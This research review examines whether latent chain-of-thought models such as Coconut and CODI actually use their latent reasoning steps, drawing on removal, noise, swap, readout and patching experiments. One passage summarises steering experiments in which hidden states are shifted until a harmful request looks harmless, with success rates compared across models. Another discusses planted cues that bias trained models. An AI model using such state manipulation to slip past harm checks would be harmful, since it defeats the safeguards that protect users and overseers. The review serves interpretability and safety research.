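Answering a question with two options can be easier than following the chain of reasoning behind it. When the options are that Eva is a gerpus or a boompus, showing that she is a gerpus takes four links, with wrong turns along the way, but ruling out boompus is much quicker. Only two statements lead to boompus: every storpus is a boompus, and Tom is a boompus. The only statement that leads to storpus is also about Tom. Eva therefore cannot be a boompus, and since one of the options must be right, she is a gerpus. A model that worked backwards like this would reason correctly without ever tracing the path from Eva to gerpus.

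The model could also use a simpler rule, such as rejecting any option linked to Tom or choosing the one grouped with Eva's categories. Twelve of the sixteen statements in the problem connect Eva, directly or through other categories, to a group that includes gerpus. Boompus belongs to a separate group of three statements about Tom. But a model that chose the more frequent option would get this problem wrong, because the statements mention boompus twice and gerpus once.

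Nobody has established which of these routes the models take, if any. Cui and colleagues suspect that the models use surface cues because ProsQA has simple logical structures and repetitive reasoning patterns, but they did not test a particular cue. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a counting rule that solves every problem in PrOntoQA, but they did not extend it to ProsQA.

There is also reason to doubt that the cue is easy to learn. A GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers sees the same problems and could learn the same cue, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured its accuracy at 76.0%. Their Coconut-trained GPT-2 gets 98.0% of the problems right and gives the same answers with no latent steps, so its training must have taught it something that questions and answers alone did not. It may have learned to follow the links within its twelve layers while it reads the question, in which case it bypasses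 its latent steps but still reasons. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that models may have internalised the steps in this way and that their experiments do not test for it.

### Corrupting the latent steps

Instead of removing latent steps, Cui and colleagues let the model finish them, then added a random noise vector to the latent embedding before the model answered. Each number in the vector had a standard deviation of 100, so in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the vector's length is about $100\sqrt{768} \approx 2{,}770$, more than a hundred times the average length of a latent embedding, 24.4. For comparison, they added the same noise to the last written token before the answer in models that write their steps.

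Accuracy on ProsQA, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training method | GPT-2, clean | GPT-2, noise | Llama, clean | Llama, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 | 89.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 80.8 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 77.5 | 46.8 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written steps | 81.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

The noise made no difference to Coconut on Llama or to CODI on GPT-2, and CoLaR was again the exception. The figure for Coconut on GPT-2 is uncertain, because Cui and colleagues give 89.0% in their main comparison and 97.8% in a later one, but both are far above guessing.

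The written-step models' scores fell to near zero with noise, which is harder to interpret. A model that had only lost its reasoning could still guess right half the time, so the noise probably stopped these models from producing either option. Comparing each latent model's scores with and without noise is more useful.

Cui and colleagues also examined which positions Coconut attends to when it answers Eva's question. The model writes "gerpus" as three tokens: "ger", "p" and "us". For each token, they listed the ten positions that received the most attention, excluding the top one, which receives a large share whatever its content. All of the listed positions were in the question, including parts of zumpus, jompus, boompus and gerpus, and none was a latent step. When they did the same for an arithmetic problem, most of the top positions were latent steps. This contrast fits the removal results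 on ProsQA, but it comes from only one problem of each type, and a position can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer much.

Zhang and colleagues tried a subtler corruption, giving the model real latent steps from the wrong problem. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produce five latent steps for each of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Then they shuffled the latent steps between questions and had the model answer. They did the same with written steps.

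| Reasoning | Accuracy before swap | Accuracy after swap | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Latent steps (Coconut) | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |

Replacing the model's latent steps with those from another question left its accuracy unchanged. The swap changed 179 answers, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the model's own latent steps gave it no advantage over another question's. The same swap with written reasoning changed more than half the model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 19.4 points.

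This result is weaker evidence about Coconut on exam questions than it may seem, because Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on PrOntoQA, not on MMLU. The model had therefore never learned to produce latent steps for exam questions, and smaller models do not need their latent steps on PrOntoQA. Llama could already write out reasoning about general knowledge before this training. A fairer test would first train both latent and written reasoning on exam questions.

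The same caution applies to their steering experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's hidden states, then shifted those states until a harmful request looked harmless. In Llama 3, shifting the written steps changed the response as intended in 50% of cases, and shifting the latent steps did so in 5%. For Llama 2, the figures were 57.9% and zero. The contrast was much smaller in two other models because their written steps were also hard to steer. The figures were 11.9% and 9.6% for Qwen 2.5, and 11.9% and zero for Falcon. Written steps also have an advantage in this test because five sentences contain many more tokens to shift than five latent steps do.

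### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Coconut does much better on ProsQA than a model trained to answer immediately, which needs explaining if latent steps contribute nothing there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the two models are trained differently, since Coconut's training includes the written solutions and the direct model's does not. In their experiments, the GPT-2 version of Coconut also made 50 passes through the data, compared with 25 for the direct and written-step models.

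To separate training from latent steps, they trained single models that can answer in three modes. The same network learns to answer directly, after written steps or after latent steps, and marker tokens in the input select the mode. All three modes share the same weights and the same training data, so any difference between them must come from what the model does when it answers. (Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had used this design earlier, for one CODI model on arithmetic.)

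On ProsQA, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Direct answer, trained alone | Three modes: direct | Three modes: latent | Three modes: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 76.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| Llama, Coconut | 87.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 76.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama, CODI | 87.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

Latent steps never improved scores by more than 0.2 points over direct answers. Even without taking any latent steps, GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 18.2 points higher than a model trained only to answer directly. On PrOntoQA, latent and direct answers were also within 0.3 points of each other.

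On arithmetic, latent steps changed Coconut's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-2 scored 22.4% when it answered directly and 22.1% after latent steps, while Llama scored 29.2% and 30.1%. With CODI, latent steps raised GPT-2's accuracy from 27.8% to 33.7% but lowered Llama's slightly, from 36.1% to 33.7%. Cywiński and colleagues had found the opposite for Llama with CODI, with 41.6% after latent steps and 36.7% without.

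The three-mode models are poor at latent arithmetic. Llama scores 56.0% when trained with CODI alone, but 22.3 points lower when trained to use all three modes. The other three models lost between 5.6 and 11.0 points. A model that has learned its latent steps badly is a weak test of what latent steps can do. This problem is much smaller on ProsQA, where most of the three-mode models are nearly as accurate as the single-mode ones.

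In the table, GPT-2's direct answers reach 94.2% with Coconut but only 79.8% with CODI, although both methods learn from written solutions. This suggests that learning from written steps is not enough to produce the higher figure. Coconut's gradual removal of those steps may explain the gap.

A pause-token control tests this directly because it keeps the stages but removes the feedback loop. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 this way. It scored 95.4% on ProsQA, compared with 98.0% for Coconut and 79.0% for GPT-2 with written steps. Hao and colleagues found an even smaller gap between the pause-token control and Coconut. Most of Coconut's advantage over written steps on this task therefore remains when the model feeds back no hidden states.

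The remaining 2.6 points do not seem to come from the latent steps either. When Aswal and colleagues removed the extra positions from both models at answer time, leaving only the question, the control scored 95.6% and Coconut 97.8%, so most of the gap remained. The gap may be a lasting effect of training, or chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap. On arithmetic, Coconut scored 35.7% and the control 26.4%, a gap of 9.3 points, which suggests that feeding back hidden states matters more there.

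*LatentRec*, a product recommendation system that Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) present in *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, builds on the idea that latent steps help mainly during training. It starts from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that predicts which product a customer will choose next from the customer's history. Each product has a code of four tokens. During training, the model takes two latent steps before it writes the code, and a small added module converts each hidden state into an input for the next step. An extra loss trains the model to predict the first token of the right code from every latent step. After training, Su and colleagues discard the module, and the model writes the code immediately.

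Without latent steps, the model's top ten suggestions included the right product for 6.56% of customers in Amazon data on beauty products, compared with 6.25% for a model that writes out its reasoning first. Restoring one latent step raised the figure to 6.60%, but slightly lowered the results for toys and sports products. A recommendation took 0.59 seconds without latent steps and 10.80 seconds with written reasoning.

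Further comparisons show where the improvement came from. Additional training without latent steps gave 6.29%, training with latent steps but without the extra loss gave 6.33%, and training with both gave 6.56%. The last increase is 3.6% in relative terms, but represents only about 50 of the 22,400 customers.

*LatentRec* shows that latent steps can improve a model during training and then be unnecessary, but it is only loosely comparable to Coconut. Its extra loss trains every latent step to predict the beginning of the final answer, so the steps have no intermediate results to work out. This encourages the model to have its answer ready before the first latent step. Predicting a purchase also does not require a chain of deductions, whereas ProsQA does.

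### Planted cues

In their planted-cue experiments, Zhang and colleagues study cue shortcuts, which a model can take with or without its latent steps. They argue that Coconut encourages such behaviour. That is true only if models without latent steps are less affected by the same data.

They did not show this. They describe fine-tuning Llama with direct answers, written steps and latent steps, but report results for planted cues only for Coconut. The Coconut model's bias towards option C shows that Coconut does not protect a model from a skewed dataset. It does not show that Coconut makes the problem worse, because any model does better by favouring C if C is right three times out of four.

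The passages added to open questions were an even stronger cue. In training, the answer was always whatever the passage was about, so the model could learn to rely on that rule. A model trained to write its steps would very likely learn it.

Zhang and colleagues base their case against latent steps on timing. Errors in the direction of a misleading passage jumped in the second epoch, when latent steps were introduced. However, their schedule replaces one written step per epoch, so only one of up to six had become latent by then. One latent step could hardly account for such a large jump. Training a written-step model on the same passages for two epochs would show whether a second pass through the data is enough to cause it.

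They also did not remove or swap the latent steps in the models that had learned the cues, so it is unclear whether those steps carried the cue. These models might have answered directly from the topic of the passage, which would combine a cue shortcut with a bypass.

### How far the bypass extends

Most of the evidence so far comes from logic tasks, and the main reply to the bypass view concerns arithmetic. Cui and colleagues found that Llama trained with CODI still solves about 30% of GSM8K-Aug problems with no latent steps, and they treat this as a sign of shortcut behaviour. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the same Llama model to answer immediately, without any latent steps, and it scored 30.1%. Llama therefore seems able to solve about 30% of these problems in a single pass.

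The CODI model scores about 56% with its latent steps and roughly 25 points lower without them. The remaining 30% need not mean that the model bypasses reasoning. A score with zero latent steps is evidence of a bypass only to the extent that it exceeds what direct training would give. This comparison is limited because it uses only total scores, and the CODI model and a directly trained model may solve different problems.

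The evidence that models bypass their latent steps remains strong on ProsQA, because the models keep their accuracy gain over the direct baseline when those steps are removed. Llama scores 87.8% when trained to answer immediately, 97.6% with Coconut and 99.0% with CODI. Removing the latent steps from the Coconut and CODI models almost never changes their answers. On arithmetic, the models do not keep their gain when the steps are removed.

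Aswal and colleagues raise a more general objection. Networks often contain several routes to the same answer, so a model may use its latent steps when they are present and fall back on another route when they are missing. Removing the steps would then show only that the model can do without them. To test for this, the team ran the model on one problem but transplanted hidden states from another problem with a different answer. If the transplanted states carry the answer, the output should shift towards the other problem's answer. On ProsQA, transplanting the hidden states of the question shifted the output strongly. Transplanting those of the latent steps had no effect, even when the team replaced them all at once.

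This evidence supports the bypass view, but Aswal and colleagues also found directions in the latent vectors to which the model's error is especially sensitive. Amplifying these directions changed Coconut's answers on ProsQA much more often than amplifying random ones. They conclude that use of latent steps is a matter of degree. However, they amplified the directions by factors of up to 100, and the effect appeared only at the high end of that range. The amplification results show that latent steps can influence the answer, but the transplants suggest that they hardly do so in normal operation.

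Models also don't always bypass their latent steps on problems of this kind. As the search view predicts, the small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch depend heavily on those steps. The shallowness of a two-layer network, which can't solve the problem in one pass, doesn't fully explain this, because a model with twelve layers, as many as GPT-2, also dropped from 91.2% to 34.1% without its latent steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that something in pretraining or fine-tuning pushes models towards the shortcut.

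The experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two groups of models also differed in other ways. The models trained from scratch used a small set of symbols instead of English and were trained to predict only the next category on the path. The fine-tuned models had to produce the final answer at every stage, which gave them far more practice at getting from the question to the answer.

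## The view that latent steps hold compressed step-by-step computation

Removing latent steps barely affects models' accuracy on ProsQA but greatly reduces it on school arithmetic, where the vectors often contain the intermediate results of an ordinary written solution. In the grass problem, those results would be 2, 4 and 3, leading to 300. Several teams conclude that latent steps do much the same calculation as written ones in less space. For that to be right, the vectors must contain the intermediate results and the answer must depend on them, but finding a number in a vector establishes only the first condition.

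### Arithmetic without the latent steps

Aswal and colleagues removed all latent steps at answer time from models they had trained on GSM8K-Aug. They did the same with the pause-token control and with a mixed-stage version of Coconut, which had a 30% chance at each training step of practising a stage other than the current one. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | GPT-2, with steps | GPT-2, without | Llama, with steps | Llama, without |
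|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause-token control | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

Without its latent steps, Coconut on GPT-2 failed 391 problems it had solved before and solved only 21 new ones. But this drop probably overstates what the steps contribute. Coconut gets 7.7% right without them, less than half the 16.8% of a GPT-2 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately. Removing the steps gives the model an unfamiliar input, which may itself lower accuracy. The pause-token control on Llama also suggests this, because its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9% in the same test although it has no fed-back hidden states to lose. CODI on GPT-2 stays above the direct baseline without its latent steps and keeps about a third of its gain.

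On GPT-2, the mixed-stage model improves to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model that writes out its steps. One of the mixed-stage model's training stages used full written solutions and no latent steps, so it may write out its steps when the latent ones are missing.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test with averaged vectors avoids this problem because it keeps all six positions. On arithmetic, it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 26.0 percentage points with Coconut and 31.5 with CODI. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.8 points with Coconut and 25.0 with CODI, to 29.9% and 31.0%. Both scores are close to the 30.1% Llama gets when trained to answer immediately, so the whole gain from latent reasoning in the two Llama models depends on vectors specific to the problem.

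The models do not need all six steps, though. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short, GPT-2's answers stopped changing after an average of 69% of the latent steps with Coconut and 54% with CODI. Llama's stopped changing after 23% with Coconut and 38% with CODI. When the models wrote out their reasoning instead, GPT-2 needed 99% of it and Llama needed 91%.

### Searching for a known solution

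If the vectors hold a compressed solution, researchers should be able to find it in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used vocabulary projection to list the ten tokens closest to each hidden state, then searched the lists automatically across 1,194 test problems.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend? The written steps are 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the hidden states project to these numbers, among others:

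| Hidden state | Numbers near the top of the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 |

(There are seven because the opening marker produces the first, and the last does not return to the network.)

The search, called backtracking, starts from the answer. It checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, then looks for 30 and 40 in earlier hidden states. From 30 it goes back to 10 and 3, and from 40 to 5 and 8. Operands must come before their result. The search ignores operators, such as plus and minus signs, because the vectors rarely contain them. A solution counts as found only if the search finds every step.

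The search found the dataset's own solution for 54% of the problems that this model answered correctly. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and accepting any known one raised the figure to 65%. Also allowing numbers from the question as operands raised it to 93%. Under that looser rule, the other three models (Coconut on Llama, and CODI on both) reached 65% to 71%. Without it, they reached only 8% to 17%, because their vectors hold results but usually not the operands.

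The looser rule is reasonable, since the model can read 10 and 3 from the question at any point. But it also makes the test much easier to pass, because a two-step problem with a correct answer now passes if a single intermediate result appears in an early enough list.

To check that the lists were not so broad that any solution would turn up, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. The best of the five appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases. This rules out the simplest kind of false positive, but solutions to other problems usually have different numbers and answers, so a harder test would be to search for wrong solutions that use the numbers in the question and end in the right answer.

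Valid solutions also appeared in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong, generally alongside a stronger wrong one. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she must have started with 100−40=60. The vectors contain 40 and 100, and 60 ranks sixth at the answer position, but the model answers 140. It seems to have calculated the allowance correctly and then added it to 100 instead of subtracting it.

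Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate of finding a solution fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it fell from 85% to 20%. Some failures come from the search method, which can miss a valid solution that is not on its list of known ones. In a problem about three people's crabs, the written solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model's vectors contain 36 and 46 but no 76, so the model probably added all three numbers at once.

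### Recovering an unknown solution

Backtracking requires a solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, forward chaining, derives a candidate solution from the vectors and tests it by changing the question. They illustrate it with CODI on Llama, using a problem in which Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The task is to find the total number awarded.

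1. **Propose a step.** The highest-ranked whole number in the third hidden state is 17. Two calculations could have produced it from the numbers available: 22−5 and 5+22−10.
2. **Change a number.** If Izzy has 6 fewer medals instead of 5, the first calculation gives 16 and the other gives 18. The vector now projects to 16, so 22−5 passes and 5+22−10 fails. Each proposed step gets three such tests.
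3. **Assemble the solution.** Working back from the answer, the method links 22−5=17, 22+17=39 and 39×10=390.

The step 22−5 passed all three tests. But 5+22−10 passed one of its three, because changing 22 to 23 raises the results of both calculations to 18. A rule that requires only one pass can therefore accept a calculation that the model did not do.

On 460 problems with suitable numbers, forward chaining recovered a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one of three tests. The rate fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and to 67% when it had to pass all three. The strictest figure is the most informative, but it may be too low because a model can change its method or make an arithmetic error when a number changes. The rates for Coconut on Llama were up to 49 points lower. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate was up to 62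 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, so a missing step may help flag wrong answers.

These tests are stronger than a search for matching numbers because they check a prediction about how a vector will change, but they do not show that the answer depends on the vector. Changing the question changes everything the network computes from it, including the answer. The model could also calculate 17 in one place and use a copy from another. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their backtracking evidence correlational and make no causal claim for forward chaining either.

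### The same numbers in control models

Aswal and colleagues asked whether intermediate results appear only in models that reason in latent steps. They projected hidden states onto the vocabulary and counted how often a position contained any intermediate result from the written solution. For comparison, they added the same extra positions to a base model with no fine-tuning and to one trained only to write its steps. The table gives accuracy in normal use and the share of positions with a match, both in per cent:

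| Model | GPT-2, accuracy | GPT-2, match | Llama, accuracy | Llama, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Written steps | 41.9 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 27.4 |
| Pause-token control | 26.4 | 62.1 | 26.8 | 58.2 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 45.4 | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8 | 42.1 | 51.7 | 9.0 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 30.2 |

Matches are about as common in an untrained Llama as in one trained with CODI, yet the untrained model answers only 7.7% of the problems correctly. Mixed-stage Coconut on Llama is the most accurate of the latent models and has the fewest matches. The pause-token control on GPT-2 has the most matches in its column, but removing its extra positions lowers its accuracy by only five points. A transformer can evidently compute intermediate results at whatever positions follow the question without feeding hidden states back, and it doesn't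 necessarily use those results there.

The comparison between CODI and the pause-token control weakens this view less than the averages suggest. On GPT-2, CODI's first, third, fifth and seventh hidden states match in 70% to 75% of problems, while the three between them almost never do. The control matches in 59% to 66% at every position. CODI's average is lower because only about half its positions hold numbers, and at those positions it matches slightly more often than the control.

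Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the first hidden state holds the first result, the second holds the second, and so on. For CODI on GPT-2, this was true of 63.9% of problems at the first position, 15.3% at the third, 3.2% at the fifth and 0.2% at the seventh. They take the decline as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. It is evidence against a scheme with one vector per written step, but a model that stores a result in every other vector would also fail this test from the second result onwards. The late positions also have few results to match, because very few problems have more than five steps. Backtracking can succeed where this test fails because it requires the results to come in a workable order, but not at fixed positions.

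Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not run backtracking or forward chaining on a pause-token control, which might pass both tests. Until someone does, the high success rates they report are good evidence that the networks calculate intermediate results, but much weaker evidence that latent recurrence produces those results.

### Replacing one intermediate result with another

Researchers can test whether a stored number affects the answer by replacing it without changing the question. In December 2025, Cywiński and colleagues did this with a CODI model built on Llama. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with different numbers to make 1,000 questions. In one question, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The steps are 3+5=8, 8×2=16 and 8+16=24.

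Vocabulary projection showed the first result, 8, in the third latent vector and the second, 16, in the fifth. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rely on this regularity in forward chaining, which assumes that a vector performs the same step when only the numbers in a question change. The answer, 24, did not appear in the latent vectors, as expected if the vectors follow the teacher's written steps, which leave out the last step.

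Cywiński and colleagues then replaced individual vectors with averages from other questions. Accuracy stayed the same when those questions had the same intermediate results, and fell clearly when the results differed, but only if the replaced vector was the third or fifth. Replacing the last two vectors with random ones did not lower accuracy. In a more specific test, they put a vector for a different second intermediate result into the fifth position and checked whether the model gave the answer that would follow from it. It did so much more often than with a random vector, though in a minority of cases. The question still implied the original answer, so the model had two conflicting sources.

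They also removed the numbers from the question while keeping its structure, by averaging the network's activations over 50 versions of each template. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost nothing. Restoring the original latent vectors brought it back to about 20%, and vectors from other questions with the same intermediate results did equally well. Vectors with different intermediate results did not help. The stored results are therefore sometimes enough to produce the answer, but the model normally also uses the question.

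This is the most direct evidence for the view, because it connects particular numbers in particular vectors to the answer. It comes from one small model and templates with exactly two intermediate results. CODI also learns to write solutions with the same weights, which may make its vectors unusually similar to text.

Other interventions suggest that some latent steps matter more than others. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies individual latent steps of Coconut and CODI in models of up to four billion parameters. According to Aswal and colleagues, it finds that the steps' influence is uneven and extends beyond neighbouring steps. They also report that Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) find that early steps are particularly influential and that researchers can use them to steer the model. Aswal and colleagues' own causal tracing also suggests that latent steps affect arithmetic.

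### Calculations that allow no shortcuts in order

Word problems vary in length and often have several solutions, which makes it hard to say what a complete latent calculation would look like. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task in which every step needs the result of the one before. Given a list of numbers $x_1,x_2,\dots$, the model starts with $s_1=x_1$ and repeats

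$$s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 6×9+1=55, which leaves 5, and the answer is 5×4+1=21. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem because it has two updates. Their standard model had three layers and took six latent steps.

On two-hop problems, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent steps. Vocabulary projection gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and simple classifiers trained on the hidden states identified it almost every time. The last input was not readable at these steps, but it appeared at the marker that closes the latent stretch and at the answer position, which attended directly to that input. In the example, the latent steps would carry 5, and the model would use 4 only at the end, to calculate 21.

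Liang and Pan tested this view by changing one input so that the model failed, then restoring hidden states from the original run one position at a time. After a change to the second input, restoring the opening marker after the second layer recovered every answer. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered up to about 70%. Restoring later steps recovered none, even though the correct intermediate result could be read from them. After a change to the last input, restoring the latent steps had no effect, and only restoring the answer position helped.

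The two-hop calculation does go through an intermediate result, but the latent steps may do little of the calculating. Restoring the opening marker, which comes before the first latent step, is enough to recover the answer, so the model seems to reach the result in its first pass and then carry it forward. Researchers can still read a number from the later steps, but restoring it has no measurable effect on the answer.

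Three-hop problems give better evidence of sequential computation. The first intermediate result became readable early in the latent steps and the second near their end, while the last input again took the direct route. Most training runs produced this pattern, but in some only the later result appeared.

On problems with four or more hops, usually only the last intermediate result was readable, and sometimes the last two. On five-hop problems, $s_4$ could appear in the early latent steps and $s_5$ in the late ones, with no sign of $s_2$ or $s_3$. At the answer position, the model then combined the last intermediate result with the last input. Liang and Pan found the same partial path on problems with 31 hops.

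They explain this by how much early information the answer needs. Multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges $\gcd(x,m)$ different values into each possible result, where $\gcd(x,m)$ is the largest number that divides both. If $m=50$ and $x=10$, ten values lead to each of only five possible results. Of the 49 multipliers in the data, 29 cause some merging, so the chance that none of the last three updates does so is about $(20/49)^3$, or 7%. The model can therefore often do well with the last few updates and a rough summary of the early inputs. But a good deal of the earlier history can survive merging, since multiplying by 2, for example, still leaves 25 possible results.

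When $m$ is prime, no values merge, and the answer depends on every input. Liang and Pan compared accuracy on problems of up to 32 inputs, in per cent:

| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 46 (2×23) | 93.6 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| 48 (2×2×2×2×3) | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
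| 50 (2×5×5) | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

With a prime modulus, CODI did little better than a model that answers immediately, and the last intermediate result was no longer readable. The results with composite moduli also support the explanation. With 46, almost every multiplier that merges values merges them only in pairs, and CODI did nearly as badly as with a prime. With 48, much more merging is possible, and CODI did almost as well as the model that used written steps. These latent models seem to compress a calculation by leaving out earlier information that matters little to the answer, and they fail when all of that information matters. Written steps have no such general limit, though the model that used them also struggled with the prime 43.

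On 31-hop problems, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20, layers from 2 to 7 and attention heads from 2 to 8, but the models still represented mainly the last one or two intermediate results. On five-hop problems, a three-layer transformer trained only on answers, with no latent steps, represented the full sequence of intermediate results, with each one readable at the next input. A five-layer version did not represent the full sequence. A transformer without latent steps can therefore learn to calculate step by step as it reads, but whether it does depends on details of its design.

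Liang and Pan also removed parts of CODI's training loss. The late intermediate results remained when they removed only the term that matches the student's hidden state to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's task of writing out the steps. In this setting, training the same weights to write out solutions affects what the latent steps contain more than the matching term that defines CODI does.

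## What removal, noise and readout tests can show

Researchers have tested latent steps by removing them, corrupting them, projecting them onto the vocabulary and transplanting them between problems. These tests measure different properties, and a latent step can have one of them without the others. Yet researchers tend to conclude from any one of the tests that a model either uses its latent steps or does not.

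### Four properties

| Property | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | An observer can recover a number or a category from the vector | Vocabulary projection, trained classifiers |
| Necessary | The model does worse without the latent step | Remove or replace the step and measure accuracy |
| Influential when present | A change to the vector changes the answer | Transplant a vector, or strengthen part of it |
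| Faithful | The vectors carry out the steps of a particular procedure | Change one step and check that the rest changes as the procedure predicts |

In Liang and Pan's two-hop problems, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent steps, but restoring it at the later steps did not correct the answer. Attention is no better than readability as a sign that a model uses a latent step. Aswal and colleagues gave extra positions to a base GPT-2 and to one trained only to write out its reasoning steps, and both attended to them considerably, although neither had been trained with such positions.

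Readouts are sometimes better at ruling out a mechanism. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each of Coconut's latent vectors in GPT-2 from the one before. Copying the previous vector accounted for 99% of the variance. Vectors that hardly change are unlikely to hold the successive stages of a search, though small differences between them could still matter. On arithmetic, copying did worse than guessing the average vector. In Llama, Coconut's vectors hardly changed on either task.

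A model may need a vector in a certain position without needing the information it carries about the problem. *CALR* (2026) gives an example from Render-of-Thought, a model whose latent steps stand for reasoning text rendered as images. Deleting or randomising these steps reduced accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but the model still scored 0.42 with latent steps from another problem and 0.43 with a constant vector. It therefore needs only something familiar in those positions, although deletion alone would have suggested that it reasons in its latent steps. A second model, with discrete latent codes, scored about 0.53 normally and 0.51 after deletion, so it hardly needed anything in those positions.

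Faithfulness requires the most evidence. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), Chang and colleagues ask whether manipulating latent vectors controls the output predictably, not only whether it changes the output. In the recruitment problem, where 3+5=8, 8×2=16 and 8+16=24, replacing 16 with 18 should give 26. An answer of 31 would also show that the replacement influenced the output, but not through this procedure. Cywiński and colleagues found that CODI's answer changed as expected after such replacements in a minority of cases.

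A representation can pass several tests and still fail another. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) proves this for a related set of properties by constructing a representation that shifts by a fixed amount whenever the text ends in a space. It fails stability, which requires two outputs with the same meaning to have the same representation, but satisfies the other three properties.

### What the noise test corrupts

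In both models, the noise that Cui and colleagues added was more than a hundred times as long as the latent vectors:

| Model | Dimensions | Length of noise | Average length of latent vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 2,770 | 24.4 | 113 |
| Llama | 2,048 | 4,530 | 44.1 | 103 |

The original vector makes up less than 1% of the corrupted vector. In GPT-2, it raises the cosine similarity between the two by about 24.4/2,770, or 0.009. Two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity 0.036 above or below zero, so the original adds less similarity than chance typically produces. In effect, the test replaces the latent vector with a very long random one, unlike anything the model saw in training.

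This removes information, but it can also stop the model from producing a sensible answer. That probably happened to the written-step models on ProsQA, which scored far below chance. Scoring near zero by always choosing the wrong option would require them to distinguish it from the right one. Counting the answers that named neither option would show whether the models had stopped giving sensible answers.

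On arithmetic, the natural baseline is the score of a model trained to answer immediately, which is about 16.5% for GPT-2. Noise reduced Coconut to 3.8% and CODI to 8.9%, so both lost more than the benefit of latent reasoning. CODI on Llama fell to 27.5%, close to its baseline of 30.1%, as expected if noise removed only that benefit.

The position of the noise also differs between the two kinds of model. In written reasoning, Cui and colleagues corrupted the token just before the answer. The model may predict its next token from that position, in which case the noise directly affects the output. After latent reasoning, a marker token with an intact embedding comes before the answer, so the model can start the answer from a clean position and give the corrupted one little attention. The collapse under noise in written steps is therefore a poor baseline for judging the latent models.

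Cui and colleagues say they add noise to "the latent token", in the singular, after latent reasoning ends, when the model has already computed all its latent vectors from clean inputs. In the method of Hao and colleagues, every latent vector stays in the context, so if the noise changed only the last of six, the other five were still available. An unchanged score would then show only that the model does not need the last vector, and it might still need the others.

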